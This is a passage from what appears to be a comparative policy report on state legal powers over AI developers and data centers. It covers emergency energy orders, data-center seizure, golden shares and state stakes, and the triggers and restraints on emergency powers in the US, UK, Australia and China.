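The act applies only to steel, so it would not raise Britain's score for AI. But a government with a majority in Parliament could pass a similar one for data centers over a weekend.

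### The energy orders of January 2026

The American example was even faster and took far less from the companies. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the energy secretary order the generation of electricity during a war or an emergency, and he decides whether an emergency exists. The department issued 21 such orders between 1977 and 2024 and 61 in roughly the next two years, according to National Law Review's *Michigan v. DOE*. The orders usually required power plants to keep running.

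On January 24, 2026, as a severe winter storm approached, Energy Secretary Chris Wright gave ERCOT, Texas's main grid operator, the power to direct data centers and other large sites to run their backup generators, which normally run only when the grid fails. He issued the Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-01* within hours of ERCOT's request, having invited such requests two days earlier. ERCOT could use the generators only as a last resort, just before or during the most severe level of grid emergency, when operators start cutting customers off. The order exempted generators that served hospitals, defense sites, emergency call centers and similar facilities.

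ERCOT's *Notice of U.S. Department of Energy Section 202(c) Order* (2026) told customers that they did not have to act until they received an email with an explicit instruction. A data center would then have to switch promptly to its own generators and stop drawing that power from the grid, but it would not have to supply power to anyone else. The government gained no right to use the computers, inspect the data or choose which programs ran, and a site with enough backup power could have kept training a model.

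The Texas order expired on January 27. A similar one for PJM, the grid operator for much of the mid-Atlantic region, began on January 26 and ended on February 2 after an extension, according to the Department of Energy's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026). Two days later, the department's *Order Granting Rehearing* (2026) confirmed that emissions and running hours under the orders would not count toward a site's environmental limits, which removed one reason for owners to resist.

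The department has repeatedly renewed this authority for short periods. The Department of Energy's *Order No. 202-26-23* (2026) gave it to PJM again for three days of hot weather in May, and another order covered four days in October. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) concluded from the May order that grid operators can increasingly count on private backup power that they may order into service.

In practice, they have barely used it. PJM warned large customers in early July to be ready to switch within 15 minutes but never told them to do so, according to Hoplamazian's *Power grids can't handle AI boom as summer heat triggers emergency orders* (2026). Backup generation did run in February, during a cold spell in Florida, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Secretary Issues Emergency Order to Deploy Backup Generation in the Mid-Atlantic* (2026).

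In September 2026 the D.C. Circuit narrowed the power in *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026), a case about an old coal plant that the department had ordered to stay open past its planned closure. The court held that section 202(c) requires a risk of substantial harm from inadequate supply that calls for immediate action by the department rather than the states. A three-day order issued during a storm at a grid operator's request fits that test much better than the coal plant order did. The Texas order also asserted an emergency across the continental United States for the whole winter, and that claim would be hard to defend after the ruling.

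Some state powers over data centers are stronger. A 2025 Texas law, SB 6, lets the grid operator disconnect data centers during grid emergencies. In July 2026, the state's regulators required one new data center to be able to shed its whole load within 30 minutes, according to Utility Dive. The grid operator PJM wanted to curtail large customers that connect without bringing new generation, but federal regulators rejected that plan in October, partly because it would intrude on the states' authority. They approved a registry of customers that draw 50 megawatts or more, which will record each site's location and power supply (T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*). An indicator that coded only national law would miss the Texas power.

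### What a seized data center is worth

Soldiers or officials who occupied an AI data center would control its chips, power supply and cooling. That would be enough if the government only wanted to stop what was happening there, since the occupiers could cut the power. The developer might still serve the same model from other sites, including some abroad.

A government that wanted a data center's computing power could wipe the machines and install its own software. AI chips can run many different models, and officials could download a strong open-weight one. They would then need skilled staff to keep the cluster working. Meta reported in 2024 that unexpected failures had interrupted the training of its largest Llama 3 model 419 times in 54 days, on a cluster of about 16,000 chips. Answering users' questions is less fragile than training, because a failure in one machine need not stop the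 others. But it still requires people who know how the site's network and software fit together, and spare parts from suppliers who may be reluctant to send them.

Obtaining a particular company's model would be much harder. Developers can encrypt the weights on the disks and keep the keys elsewhere. A copy in a running machine's memory disappears when the power goes off, so a seizure that cut the power would destroy that copy. If the developer rents its machines, the building's owner may not have the keys. A power over "facilities" could then give the government the building and chips but not the model, which would stay with a tenant the order did not name.

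The Nexperia dispute is evidence of how much a company's foreign units can withhold from whoever controls its headquarters. In October 2025 Nexperia's Chinese units stopped following instructions from the Netherlands, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets* (2026). About 70% of the company's shipments had come from a plant in Dongguan, according to the head of the Chinese business, cited in Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The Dutch managers had legal authority over that plant but could not make it ship chips.

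Software was also used as a weapon in the dispute. Staff accounts at the Chinese operations stopped working in March 2026, and by the end of August those operations had built their own new system, according to a Wingtech filing reported in Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets*. That is one side's account, but something similar could plausibly happen in a data center seizure. A developer could revoke passwords and keys remotely within minutes, and replacing a missing model would take far longer than replacing business software.

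The success of a takeover also depends partly on whether the workers cooperate. Steelworkers at Scunthorpe wanted the furnaces to stay lit, and Truman's steel managers kept working. AI engineers might be less cooperative. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. They were objecting to their own board, though, and had an offer of jobs at Microsoft. A government at war could appeal to patriotism and might persuade many engineers to stay. Among the four countries, only China has a mobilization law that plainly lets officials assign the engineers to the work.

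This changes how useful each kind of takeover is to the state. Requisitioning a building ranks low on control and gives the state little beyond hardware. Forced management leaves ownership unchanged but gives the state much more, because a new chief executive can ask for the keys, tell engineers to retrain the model, and dismiss those who refuse. The codebook should therefore ask separately whether a takeover law covers buildings, chips, software and weights, staff, and management. Britain's emergency regulations might cover most of these for 30 days at a time, while Australia's intervention power covers software in detail but only for responding to an attack.

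In the United States, a president who seized a data center under section 18 would still need access to the model. If the developer had kept the encryption keys, the president would have to go back to the Defense Production Act, under which the government's claim to a company's weights is weakest.

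## Special shares and state stakes

A special share gives the state a few lasting rights in a company that otherwise stays private, whereas a takeover gives it the whole company at once. Officials can use the special share's rights without an emergency or a court order because the company's own rules grant them.

### How one percent can be enough

A company's charter, also called its bylaws or articles, sets out who decides what. Shareholders normally have votes in proportion to their shares, so an investor with 1% has almost no influence. But a charter can also require one named shareholder's consent to close a factory, or let that shareholder fill a board seat or approve the choice of chief editor, almost regardless of how many shares it holds.

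A majority owner chooses most of the board and can therefore decide almost anything, while the holder of a special share can usually only block decisions listed in the company's charter. Regulators act from outside the company, under rules that apply to a whole industry, and normally have to find a violation before they punish a company. A state shareholder can refuse consent to a lawful plan, and the director it appoints sees the plan before the public does.

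### China's stakes in internet companies

The Chinese Communist Party's 2013 reform program proposed experimenting with "special management shares in important state-owned media enterprises" (translation published by the USC US-China Institute). According to Global Finance's *Picking Golden Shares Over Tech Crackdown*, the state has used such shares since 2015 to keep control of its own companies while giving up majority holdings.

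Officials soon applied the idea to private companies. In 2016 China's media regulator advised state groups to demand at least 1% of their shares, a board seat and the right to review content, according to a Financial Times report carried by the NZ Herald.

In May 2017 the Cyberspace Administration of China included special management shares in a regulation on online news services. The provision covers providers that "meet the conditions" and leaves the details to later measures, which the agency does not appear to have published. Sayari's *China's Use of Golden Shares* (2024), a report by a corporate-data company, treats the provision as an order to every provider, which is broader than the Chinese text. The provision is the closest Chinese law comes to a general power to demand a share, but it applies only to online news services.

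The best-known stakes are each about 1% of a Chinese subsidiary.

| Group | Subsidiary | State shareholder | Date | Known rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo | Beijing Weimeng Technology | WangTouTongDa, owned by the state internet fund | April 2020 | A director |
| ByteDance | Beijing ByteDance Technology, now Beijing Douyin Information Service | WangTouZhongWen, a joint vehicle of three state groups | April 2021 | One of three directors, with special rights over content |
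| Kuaishou | Beijing Kuaishou Technology | Beijing Radio and Television Station | 2022 | A director; the company denied that the broadcaster had a veto |
| Alibaba | Guangzhou Lujiao Information Technology | WangTouSuiCheng, owned by the state internet fund | January 2023 | Apparently a director |
| Tencent | Shenzhen Yayue Technology | WangTouZhiCheng, linked to the Cyberspace Administration | October 2023 | Not public |

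Only ByteDance's terms are public in any detail, because the Financial Times saw the documents. The three state groups paid 2 million yuan for their 1% and gave the board seat to Wu Shugang, who had headed the Cyberspace Administration division that supervises online commentary. He votes on strategy, mergers, the use of profits, and the appointment and pay of the top three executives.

The other two directors can outvote Wu on some of those matters, but the charter protects his power over content. The company needs his approval to appoint or dismiss its editor-in-chief, who is in effect its head censor. He can also chair a "content safety committee" or pick its chair.

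The state put its money into subsidiaries because they hold the operating licenses. ByteDance said its unit held the licenses for Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and for the news app Toutiao, and had no say in global operations. According to Weibo's prospectus for its 2021 Hong Kong listing, available on HKEXnews, four employees owned the other 99% of Weimeng, which held the permits. Sayari instead places the state's stake in Weimeng Chuangke, which the prospectus lists as a separate company with different shareholders. The prospectus is the better source, and Sayari's mistake shows how easily a coder could assign a share to the wrong company.

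An app cannot legally run without its license, so the subsidiary that holds the license is a good place for the state to have influence. But an AI developer's licensed subsidiary may not own the model weights or employ the researchers, and rights in one subsidiary do not automatically extend to another.

### What a board seat leaves out

State investments often carry no special control rights. The Cyberspace Administration and the finance ministry set up the China Internet Investment Fund in 2017, and by May 2022 it had invested in more than 40 technology companies. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor then at the University of Hong Kong, concluded in Oman Observer's *China's golden tech grab* (2022) that most of these investments did not appear to be golden shares. She listed the AI company SenseTime among the investments, but named only ByteDance and Weibo as companies where the fund or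 its affiliates had taken a board seat.

Zhang also points out that a director can veto only what comes before the board. Directors debate mergers and stock listings but rarely discuss how a company handles users' data day to day. At an AI developer, a state director might block a sale to a foreign buyer and never hear about a change to the training data or to what the chatbot refuses to answer. ByteDance's charter partly addressed this by letting the state's director approve the person who makes daily decisions about content.

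Having a board seat did not make the state more lenient with Weibo. The Cyberspace Administration fined the company 44 times between January and November 2021, for a total of just over $2 million, while an entity the agency backed held the seat. Regulators would have had the power to do this without the seat. Weibo warns in its annual report for 2025, available on HKEXnews, that officials could impose the same kinds of penalties that Didi faced. The special share mainly gives the state early information and a way to block decisions quietly.

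### State money in Chinese AI developers

The state now holds small stakes in many Chinese model developers. The main investor is the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, which the industry and finance ministries launched in January 2025 with about 60 billion yuan. It holds 0.28% of DeepSeek and 0.80% of the speech and language company iFlytek, and led a funding round at Moonshot AI, according to *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally of registry records and press reports on the Chinese portal Sina. The tally also lists six large-model developers that the older internet fund has backed.

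The national fund also agreed to invest in Kuaishou's video-generation business, according to TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026). At the city level, a state-backed Hangzhou fund joined a funding round at Zhipu AI in March 2025, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, designed its first outside funding round, in June 2026, to keep investors out of decisions. Investors had to put their money into a limited partnership that he manages, with no votes and a five-year ban on selling. The only exception was the national fund, which bought shares in DeepSeek directly, with voting rights, according to The Standard's *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure*, which relays a report by The Information that Reuters could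 not verify.

The state telecoms companies China Mobile and China Telecom joined the second round, in October. State money made up more than a fifth of the total, but most outside investors still had no vote (World Journal, 世界新聞網's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*). Some state investors stayed out because they would not accept those terms.

The national fund holds 0.28% of DeepSeek, so it would lose any contested vote. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reports that Liang stayed in charge by contributing around 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan raised in the first round. The fund could block a decision only if DeepSeek's charter gave it extra rights, as ByteDance's did for Wu. Outsiders cannot easily check this because DeepSeek is a private company with no routine disclosure duties, as AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies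 DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* notes. Nobody appears to have reported a state veto at any leading Chinese model developer. A coder should record a state stake in DeepSeek, but there is no evidence yet of a golden share.

### US Steel, Intel and OpenAI

The US government used to take stakes in companies to rescue them. A student brief published by GW Law contrasts China's shares with the stakes Washington took in troubled banks during the 2008 financial crisis, which were meant to supply cash, not to control what the banks did. The golden share in US Steel, however, is meant to give the government control.

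President Biden blocked the Japanese company Nippon Steel from buying US Steel in January 2025. He used section 721 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president stop foreign takeovers that threaten national security and does not expire with the rest of the act. President Trump let the purchase go ahead that June on the condition that the companies sign a national security agreement. Under the deal, the government received a single share.

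US Steel's charter now requires the president's consent before the company cuts its promised investment, moves its headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sends production or jobs abroad, or closes plants before certain dates. The charter gives this right to Donald Trump by name while he is president, and then to the Treasury and Commerce departments. The government also appoints one director.

In September 2025 the company planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, but reversed itself after the administration objected. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *The Socialist Temptation of Sam Altman* describes this as the government exercising its veto. According to press accounts at the time, a warning from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that the president would use the share was enough to reverse the decision.

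The government's stake in Intel is much larger than its stake in US Steel but gives it much less power. In August 2025 it agreed to buy nearly 10% of the chipmaker for $8.9 billion, which made it the largest shareholder, according to SAN's *The government may become a part-owner of OpenAI*. It paid with grants that it had already awarded to Intel. It got no board seats (Thubron, 2026, *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*), and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It can buy another 5% if Intel gives up majority control of its chip factories, which discourages a sale but does not forbid one. An indicator that ranked stakes by percentage would wrongly suggest that the government has far more control over Intel than over US Steel.

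The US government does not appear to have taken a stake in a leading AI developer yet. In mid-2026 OpenAI discussed giving it 5% of the company, worth nearly $43 billion. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted Google, Meta and Anthropic to contribute the same share to a public fund modeled on Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Anthropic was reportedly not part of the talks. Creating the fund would probably take an act of Congress, according to SAN.

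Nothing in these reports suggests that the 5% would carry a veto. Small non-voting stakes are the mildest of the options for governments described in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026). Kalash also cites reports that India may take a small stake in the developer Sarvam AI in return for public computing. Either stake would give a government money and perhaps influence, but no legal power to command the company.

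### Britain's special shares and the European courts

British governments made golden shares famous in the 1980s, when they sold state companies to private investors. They could write their own terms into a company's articles because they still owned it. The government still holds a special share, with a face value of £1, in each of the defense manufacturers BAE Systems and Rolls-Royce. These shares entrench rules that cap any foreign investor's stake at 15% and require most directors to be British. Rolls-Royce also needs the government's consent to sell its nuclear business. At QinetiQ, a defense research company, the special share lets the government make certain investors sell their holdings on national security grounds.

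A minister could use a special share like the one Britain holds in BAE to stop a hostile buyer, but not to demand a product or change one. With a similar share in an AI developer, Britain could keep the model's weights from passing to a foreign owner, but it would have no say over how the model behaves.

Australia got a similar result through legislation rather than a special share. The Qantas Sale Act 1992 requires the airline to cap foreign ownership at 49% and keep its main operations in Australia. Like a special share, the law applies to only one company.

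Golden shares are harder for governments to keep in the European Union because its treaties protect the free movement of capital between countries. The EU's Court of Justice reasons that investors will hesitate to buy into a company if a government can block their decisions. It accepts a special right only if the right serves a serious public interest, goes no further than necessary and rests on precise criteria that investors can know in advance and challenge in court.

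On June 4, 2002, the European Court of Justice ruled on whether France and Belgium could keep special shares in energy companies. France's share required its minister's approval before anyone bought large holdings in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine and let the state oppose sales of certain assets. The court accepted that France had a legitimate interest in securing its oil supply but struck the share down because investors could not tell when the minister would refuse approval. Belgium could oppose the sale of gas pipelines and certain management decisions. The court let it keep these powers because the minister could step in only afterwards, within strict deadlines and for stated reasons that a court could review.

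Britain lost a case in 2003 over its special share in the airport company BAA. It had argued that the share was an ordinary company-law arrangement that private shareholders could also make. The judges ruled that the state had created the restriction, so it had to justify it like any other state measure. Portugal lost in 2010, days after using its golden share in Portugal Telecom to block the sale of a Brazilian mobile business to Spain's Telefónica.

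Britain has since left the EU, so these rulings no longer threaten its golden shares. EU governments can invoke a treaty exception for the production of arms, but it would fit a general-purpose AI model poorly. If France wanted a golden share in Mistral, the French AI developer, it would do better to copy Belgium's version. The US Steel share would probably fail the court's test, because the charter lists the decisions that need the president's consent but sets no criteria for when the president may refuse.

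### Whether a share belongs in the index

Unlike the other four powers, a share binds only one company. Wu's seat at ByteDance, for example, gives the state no power over Moonshot. A requisition law applies to any data center that meets its conditions, including those not yet built.

Governments also tend to get shares by using another power. Washington could ask for the US Steel share because it could block the merger. Intel agreed to hand over equity about two weeks after Trump demanded that its chief executive resign. Alibaba sold its 1% after a two-year crackdown on technology companies. Scoring both the power to block a merger and the share obtained with it would partly count the same leverage twice.

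But a share can outlast the pressure that produced it. A future administration that would never have blocked the Nippon deal will still inherit the veto and be able to enforce it in court, which makes the veto a latent power in the strict sense. Because there are so few frontier developers, a veto inside one of them could matter as much as a statute.

Disclosure is the bigger problem. Anyone can read the charters of US Steel and BAE, but the rights at ByteDance became public because a newspaper saw the documents. According to Sayari, Chinese company records don't label golden shares, so analysts look for clues such as a 1% holding or a new director with a background at the regulator. A country score that counted known shares would understate state power where less is disclosed, and could easily rank Britain above China because British companies publish their articles.

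The indicator should therefore score laws that let a government demand a share, and list known shares separately by company, without counting them in the country score. The United States gets some credit for section 721, but only where a foreign buyer is involved, because the president has no deal to approve if a developer has no foreign investors. Britain and Australia can also attach conditions, probably including a share, when they review certain acquisitions. China gets credit for its 2017 rule on online news, which would cover an AI developer only if it also ran a qualifying news service. China's 2023 measures on generative AI do not require a share.

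The rule also treats two similar-looking American proposals differently. *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) describes a Senate bill from Bernie Sanders that would claim 50% of every "systemically important" company in the AI industry, from model developers to chipmakers. If Congress passed the bill, the US score should rise immediately, even before the government received any shares. OpenAI's proposed 5% stake would be a gift from one company, so it should not change the score.

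## What switches a power on and what holds it back

Officials can use a special share whenever one of its listed decisions comes up. Most other powers are available only under certain conditions, and even then the law limits how officials may use them.

The rules for starting and limiting a power can matter more than what the power lets officials demand. China's mobilization law and Britain's emergency regulations both let officials requisition a data center. But the Chinese law sets no maximum length for a mobilization, so officials could keep the building for years, and Chinese courts do not hear lawsuits against acts of state in national defense. British regulations lapse within seven days of reaching Parliament unless both houses approve them, and after 30 days even if they do, so ministers would have to return to Parliament every month to keep the building. British courts can also strike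 the regulations down.

### Triggers

A trigger is a condition that must hold before officials can use a power. Some powers have no trigger. Article 14 of China's National Intelligence Law, for example, lets an agency call on a company for help at any time, as long as the agency is doing lawful intelligence work.

Other powers require an official's finding, a formal judgment that certain facts exist. The president can use the Defense Production Act to put government orders first only after deeming this necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the main American sanctions law, requires a declared emergency. The power to take over wire communications under section 706 of the Communications Act requires war or a threat of war.

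A requirement to declare an emergency can be much easier to meet than a requirement to make a finding, though it sounds stricter. An American president can declare a national emergency alone and within hours. Australia's home affairs minister can authorize an intervention in a data center without a declared emergency, but must first make several specific findings about a cyber incident and the company's response to it. A coder should therefore record the type of condition, how specific it is, and who judges whether it holds.

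### Restraints

A restraint is anything in law that limits the use of a power once it has been triggered, or that controls who can trigger it.

| Restraint | Example |
|---|---|
| Who declares | The Standing Committee of China's national legislature decides whether to begin a defense mobilization |
| Who must approve | A judicial commissioner must approve a British technical capability notice |
| How long it lasts | An Australian cyber intervention can last up to 20 days |
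| Court review | The D.C. Circuit narrowed the US energy secretary's emergency power in September 2026 |
| Compensation | Australia's constitution requires "just terms" when the federal government acquires property |
| Publicity | The US president must publish a declaration of national emergency |
| Expiry | The Defense Production Act lapses unless Congress keeps renewing it |

A time limit on each use of a power is different from an expiry date on the power itself. Australian officials must leave a data center after 20 days, but the law that let them in stays in force, and they could use it again after another attack. If the Defense Production Act expired, the US government would lose the power the act gives it.

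A requirement to pay compensation makes a power more expensive to use but does not remove it. The requirement would hardly deter a government from requisitioning a building for a month, but fair payment for a whole frontier developer could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, which the legislature would normally have to approve. Publicity strengthens the other restraints, because legislators and voters cannot object to an order they do not know about.

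### The Indicator of Emergency Powers

Bjørnskov and Voigt have scored several of these restraints as they appear in constitutions. Their Indicator of Emergency Powers covers 351 constitutions, some no longer in force, and draws on the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of constitutional texts. It has six elements, and a higher score on each means more freedom for the executive.

| Element | Marks |
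|---|---|
| Who declares the emergency | 2 if the head of government or the government; 1 if the text is vague; 0 if the legislature or another body, usually a court |
| Who approves it | 3 if nobody needs to; 2 if the head of government or the government; 1 if vague; 0 if the legislature or another body |
| Permitted grounds | 3 for internal security or general danger; 2 for an economic emergency or a threat to the constitution; 1 for other or vague grounds; 0 for only war and natural disasters |
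| Dissolving parliament | 1 if allowed during the emergency; 0 if not |
| Suspending rights | 3 if the government can suspend all rights; 2 if some; 1 if vague; 0 if none |
| Censorship and expropriation | 2 if the state can take property without due compensation; 1 if it can censor the media |

The first three elements measure how hard it is to declare an emergency, and the other three measure what the government gains by declaring one. If a constitution provides for several kinds of emergency, Bjørnskov and Voigt code the kind that gives the government the most power. They score each element from 0 to 1, add the six scores and rescale the total to the same range. All six count equally because no widely accepted theory ranks their importance.

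Suppose a constitution lets the prime minister declare an emergency on grounds of internal security, but requires parliament's approval and forbids dissolving parliament. It also allows the government to suspend some rights and censor the press, but not to seize property without payment. Dividing each mark by its maximum gives 1, 0, 1, 0, 0.67 and 0.5, which average to a score of about 0.53.

Actual scores vary widely. Ghana's 1957 constitution scored 0.14 and its 1969 constitution 0.51, after the power to declare an emergency passed to the head of government. Hungary's 2011 constitution scored 0.71. Democracies and autocracies both average 0.31, so the text of an emergency clause is a poor guide to the type of regime.

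Bjørnskov and Voigt then used cluster analysis, a method that sorts cases into groups whose members resemble each other more than they resemble outsiders. They tried between two and ten groups and settled on six:

- "Domestic security" constitutions are long, and the legislature typically approves the emergency.
- "Middle of the road" constitutions are close to average on most counts.
- "Serious on rights" constitutions are shorter and older, and protect rights well. The US constitution is in this group.
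- "Current design" contains many fairly recent constitutions, including China's.
- "Strong legislature" constitutions make emergencies hard to declare without the legislature.
- "Easy rights suspenders" allow governments to set rights aside broadly. France's 1958 constitution is one.

The last group has the highest average score, 0.49. The "serious on rights" and "strong legislature" groups average about 0.25, and the other three about 0.35. Hungary's constitution is in the "strong legislature" group despite its very high score, and Bjørnskov and Voigt acknowledge that this group and the "easy rights suspenders" may be less clearly defined than the rest.

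### Why coding constitutions is not enough

Bjørnskov and Voigt deliberately leave out emergency powers that come from statutes. That suits a study of constitutions, but nearly every power over AI developers and data centers comes from a statute or a regulation. The American score gives no weight to the Defense Production Act, IEEPA or export controls. None of the six groups includes the United Kingdom or Australia. Only the element on expropriation comes close to a power over a data center, and it does not measure whether the state could take the building and pay for it.

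Studies of European constitutions have the same gap. *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (Horváth, 2025) compares 40 constitutions and finds that all but two mention emergencies in some way. Horváth leaves out statutes to keep the comparison manageable, and excludes the United Kingdom because it has no codified constitution. But he notes that France's *état d'urgence* (state of emergency) comes from an act of parliament. Spain's constitution names three emergency regimes without describing when the government can declare them, so he had to consult a statute to classify them.

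A better precedent for coding AI powers is a database by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. It lists 137 statutory powers that may become available when the president declares a national emergency, and 13 more that need a declaration by Congress. Each entry gives the subject, the trigger and past uses, and users can sort the powers by how tightly the law restricts the president. The database covers only the United States and only powers that depend on a national emergency. It would not include an order under Title I of the Defense Production Act or a letter like Lutnick's to Anthropic, because neither requires a national emergency.

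### How American emergencies begin and end

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets the procedure for declaring a national emergency. The president sends a proclamation to Congress, publishes it in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), and names the statutes he intends to use, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *One Year of Trump's Energy Emergency in Context and in Court* (2026). The emergency ends after a year unless he publishes a notice continuing it. The act does not define an emergency.

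Congress can end an emergency earlier, and the act provides a fast-track procedure. Originally, the two houses could do this without the president's agreement. *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet by the watchdog group POGO, explains that the Supreme Court held such legislative vetoes unconstitutional in 1983. Congress must now pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto, so opponents of an emergency usually need a two-thirds vote in both houses. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions.

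The one-year limit is therefore weak in practice. The Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* shows that presidents have kept the first emergency under IEEPA, declared over Iran in 1979, in force ever since. Members of the U.S. Congress proposed in 2025 that an emergency lapse after 20 working days of each house unless Congress approves it. The president would then need a majority to keep an emergency in force, whereas his opponents now need two-thirds to end one.

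IEEPA, passed in 1977, also requires the president to identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes at least largely from abroad. The president may then block, regulate, prohibit or compel dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. A threat from a domestic developer's model would not qualify by itself, but the risk of a foreign government using the model could.

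An order under IEEPA could stop an American developer from serving users in a particular country. It could also affect data centers. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed using the act to make American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models. The act would not let the president control how Americans use an American model. It also exempts the exchange of information and informational materials, which helped TikTok persuade judges to block restrictions on its app in 2020. A developer could argue that the exemption covers a chatbot's answers.

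Some emergencies that a president could use are already in effect. The Brennan Center's list, updated to June 2026, includes one on the security of technology supply chains, declared in 2019, and one on American investment in sensitive foreign technologies, including AI, declared in 2023. A president can issue new orders under an existing emergency if the orders address the same threat.

### The ruling on emergency tariffs

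In February 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court limited what a president can do under IEEPA, ruling 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the act does not authorize tariffs. President Trump had declared emergencies over illegal drugs and the trade deficit, then used the act to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country.

The binding part of the opinion relies on the text of IEEPA, which lists nine verbs, including "investigate", "regulate", "direct and compel" and "prohibit", but does not mention tariffs. The government argued that a tariff is a way to "regulate" imports. The Court replied that the government could not name any statute in which a power to regulate includes a power to tax.

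Chief Justice John Roberts also relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive must show clear authorization from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. He found no exception to the doctrine for emergency statutes and repeated an old warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". The Court had used the same doctrine in 2023, when it held that a power to "waive or modify" student aid rules did not let President Biden cancel $430 billion of debt.

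Only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026), Justice Elena Kagan and two others thought the ordinary meaning of the words was enough. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, dissenting with two others, thought the act clearly authorized tariffs and that the doctrine should not extend to foreign affairs statutes. So the Court has not settled whether the doctrine applies to emergency or national security powers.

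Justices Gorsuch and Barrett both accept the major questions doctrine but disagree about what it is. Gorsuch treats it as a rule that protects Congress's power, so an unclear statute is not enough even if the government's reading is plausible. Barrett treats it as part of finding the most natural reading in context. The difference could decide a case about the Defense Production Act. If a judge thought the slightly better reading of the act let the government force a company to retrain its model, the government would have a chance under Barrett's approach but would probably lose under Gorsuch's.

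The doctrine would do little against an order for priority access, which the act plainly authorizes. It is a stronger defense against an order to retrain a model, because the government would be finding a new power in a law from 1950. The government could answer that an order to one company is far less significant than tariffs on the whole economy. It could also point out that Roberts stressed Congress's exclusive power to tax, and accepted that Congress may intend to give presidents flexibility on national security.

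The ruling complicates the scoring of latent powers. Six justices treated the fact that no president had found a tariff power in IEEPA in almost 50 years as strong evidence that it did not exist. A law that expressly allows requisition should still score equally highly whether or not it is in regular use. But when officials rely on general wording to claim a power the law doesn't mention, long disuse makes the claim less likely to survive in court, and the coder should mark it as uncertain.

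Trump responded by imposing new tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which no president had used before. Section 122 caps tariffs at 15% and 150 days, whereas the government had claimed that IEEPA limited neither the rate nor the duration. Court review can also be slow. Lower courts ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in 2025 but left them in force during the appeals, so importers kept paying them until the Supreme Court ruled.

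### Britain, Australia and China

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 has much stricter safeguards than the American emergency laws. Before making emergency regulations, ministers must conclude that an emergency exists or is imminent, that the measures are urgent, and that existing laws are inadequate or too slow. Each measure must be proportionate. If Parliament is not sitting, ministers must arrange its recall, and both houses can vote to end the regulations early. The regulations cannot amend the Human Rights Act, and courts can strike them down for violating it.

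The requirement that existing laws be inadequate is a major limit on Britain's emergency power. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health legislation and a new act of Parliament instead. A government that wanted to command an AI developer would probably also use another law, since a national security notice needs no emergency and does not go before Parliament. Ministers are therefore least likely to use the British power with the strongest safeguards.

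Australia's constitution has no emergency chapter, so the federal government relies mainly on ordinary statutes and on Parliament's power to legislate for defense, which courts interpret more broadly in wartime. In 1951 the High Court struck down a law banning the Communist Party, because Parliament did not have the final say on whether the party threatened the country's defense.

Under the National Emergency Declaration Act 2020, the governor-general can declare an emergency for up to three months at a time on the prime minister's advice. Parliament cannot veto the declaration. A declaration mainly makes powers in other laws easier to use and does not let ministers command a developer. The states have broader emergency powers. During a state of disaster in Victoria, for example, a minister can take possession of private property, which would include a data center in Melbourne. The federal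 power to intervene after a cyber incident can be used only in narrow circumstances, but court review is weaker because Parliament exempted those decisions from the main judicial review statute. A company could still ask the High Court to rule that officials had exceeded their powers.

China's constitution lets the Standing Committee declare a state of emergency across the country or in whole provinces, and lets the State Council, China's cabinet, declare one in parts of a province. China has not formally declared one since this wording entered the constitution in 2004, even during the pandemic, because officials did not need to. The Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, lets county governments and those above them requisition equipment and sites to deal with disasters and other sudden events, but they must return the property and pay compensation.

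A coder who read only China's constitution would see that national bodies control emergencies but miss what county officials can do on their own. The Communist Party also leads both the legislature and the cabinet, so a rule about which of them declares an emergency restrains the leadership less than it would in a country with competing parties.

### Free speech as a restraint

Congress can overcome a major questions objection by writing a clearer law, but that would not overcome a First Amendment objection, because the amendment bars laws that abridge freedom of speech. A developer could raise a First Amendment objection to an order to get a license before releasing a model, or to an order to change one.

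A rule that requires official permission before publication is a prior restraint, which American courts treat with special suspicion. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) distinguish a direct ban on publication from a licensing system run by an agency. They think classifying AI research would amount to a ban, which the government could justify only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They expect courts to accept licensing of model releases if the procedure is fair, though Congress would first have to authorize it.

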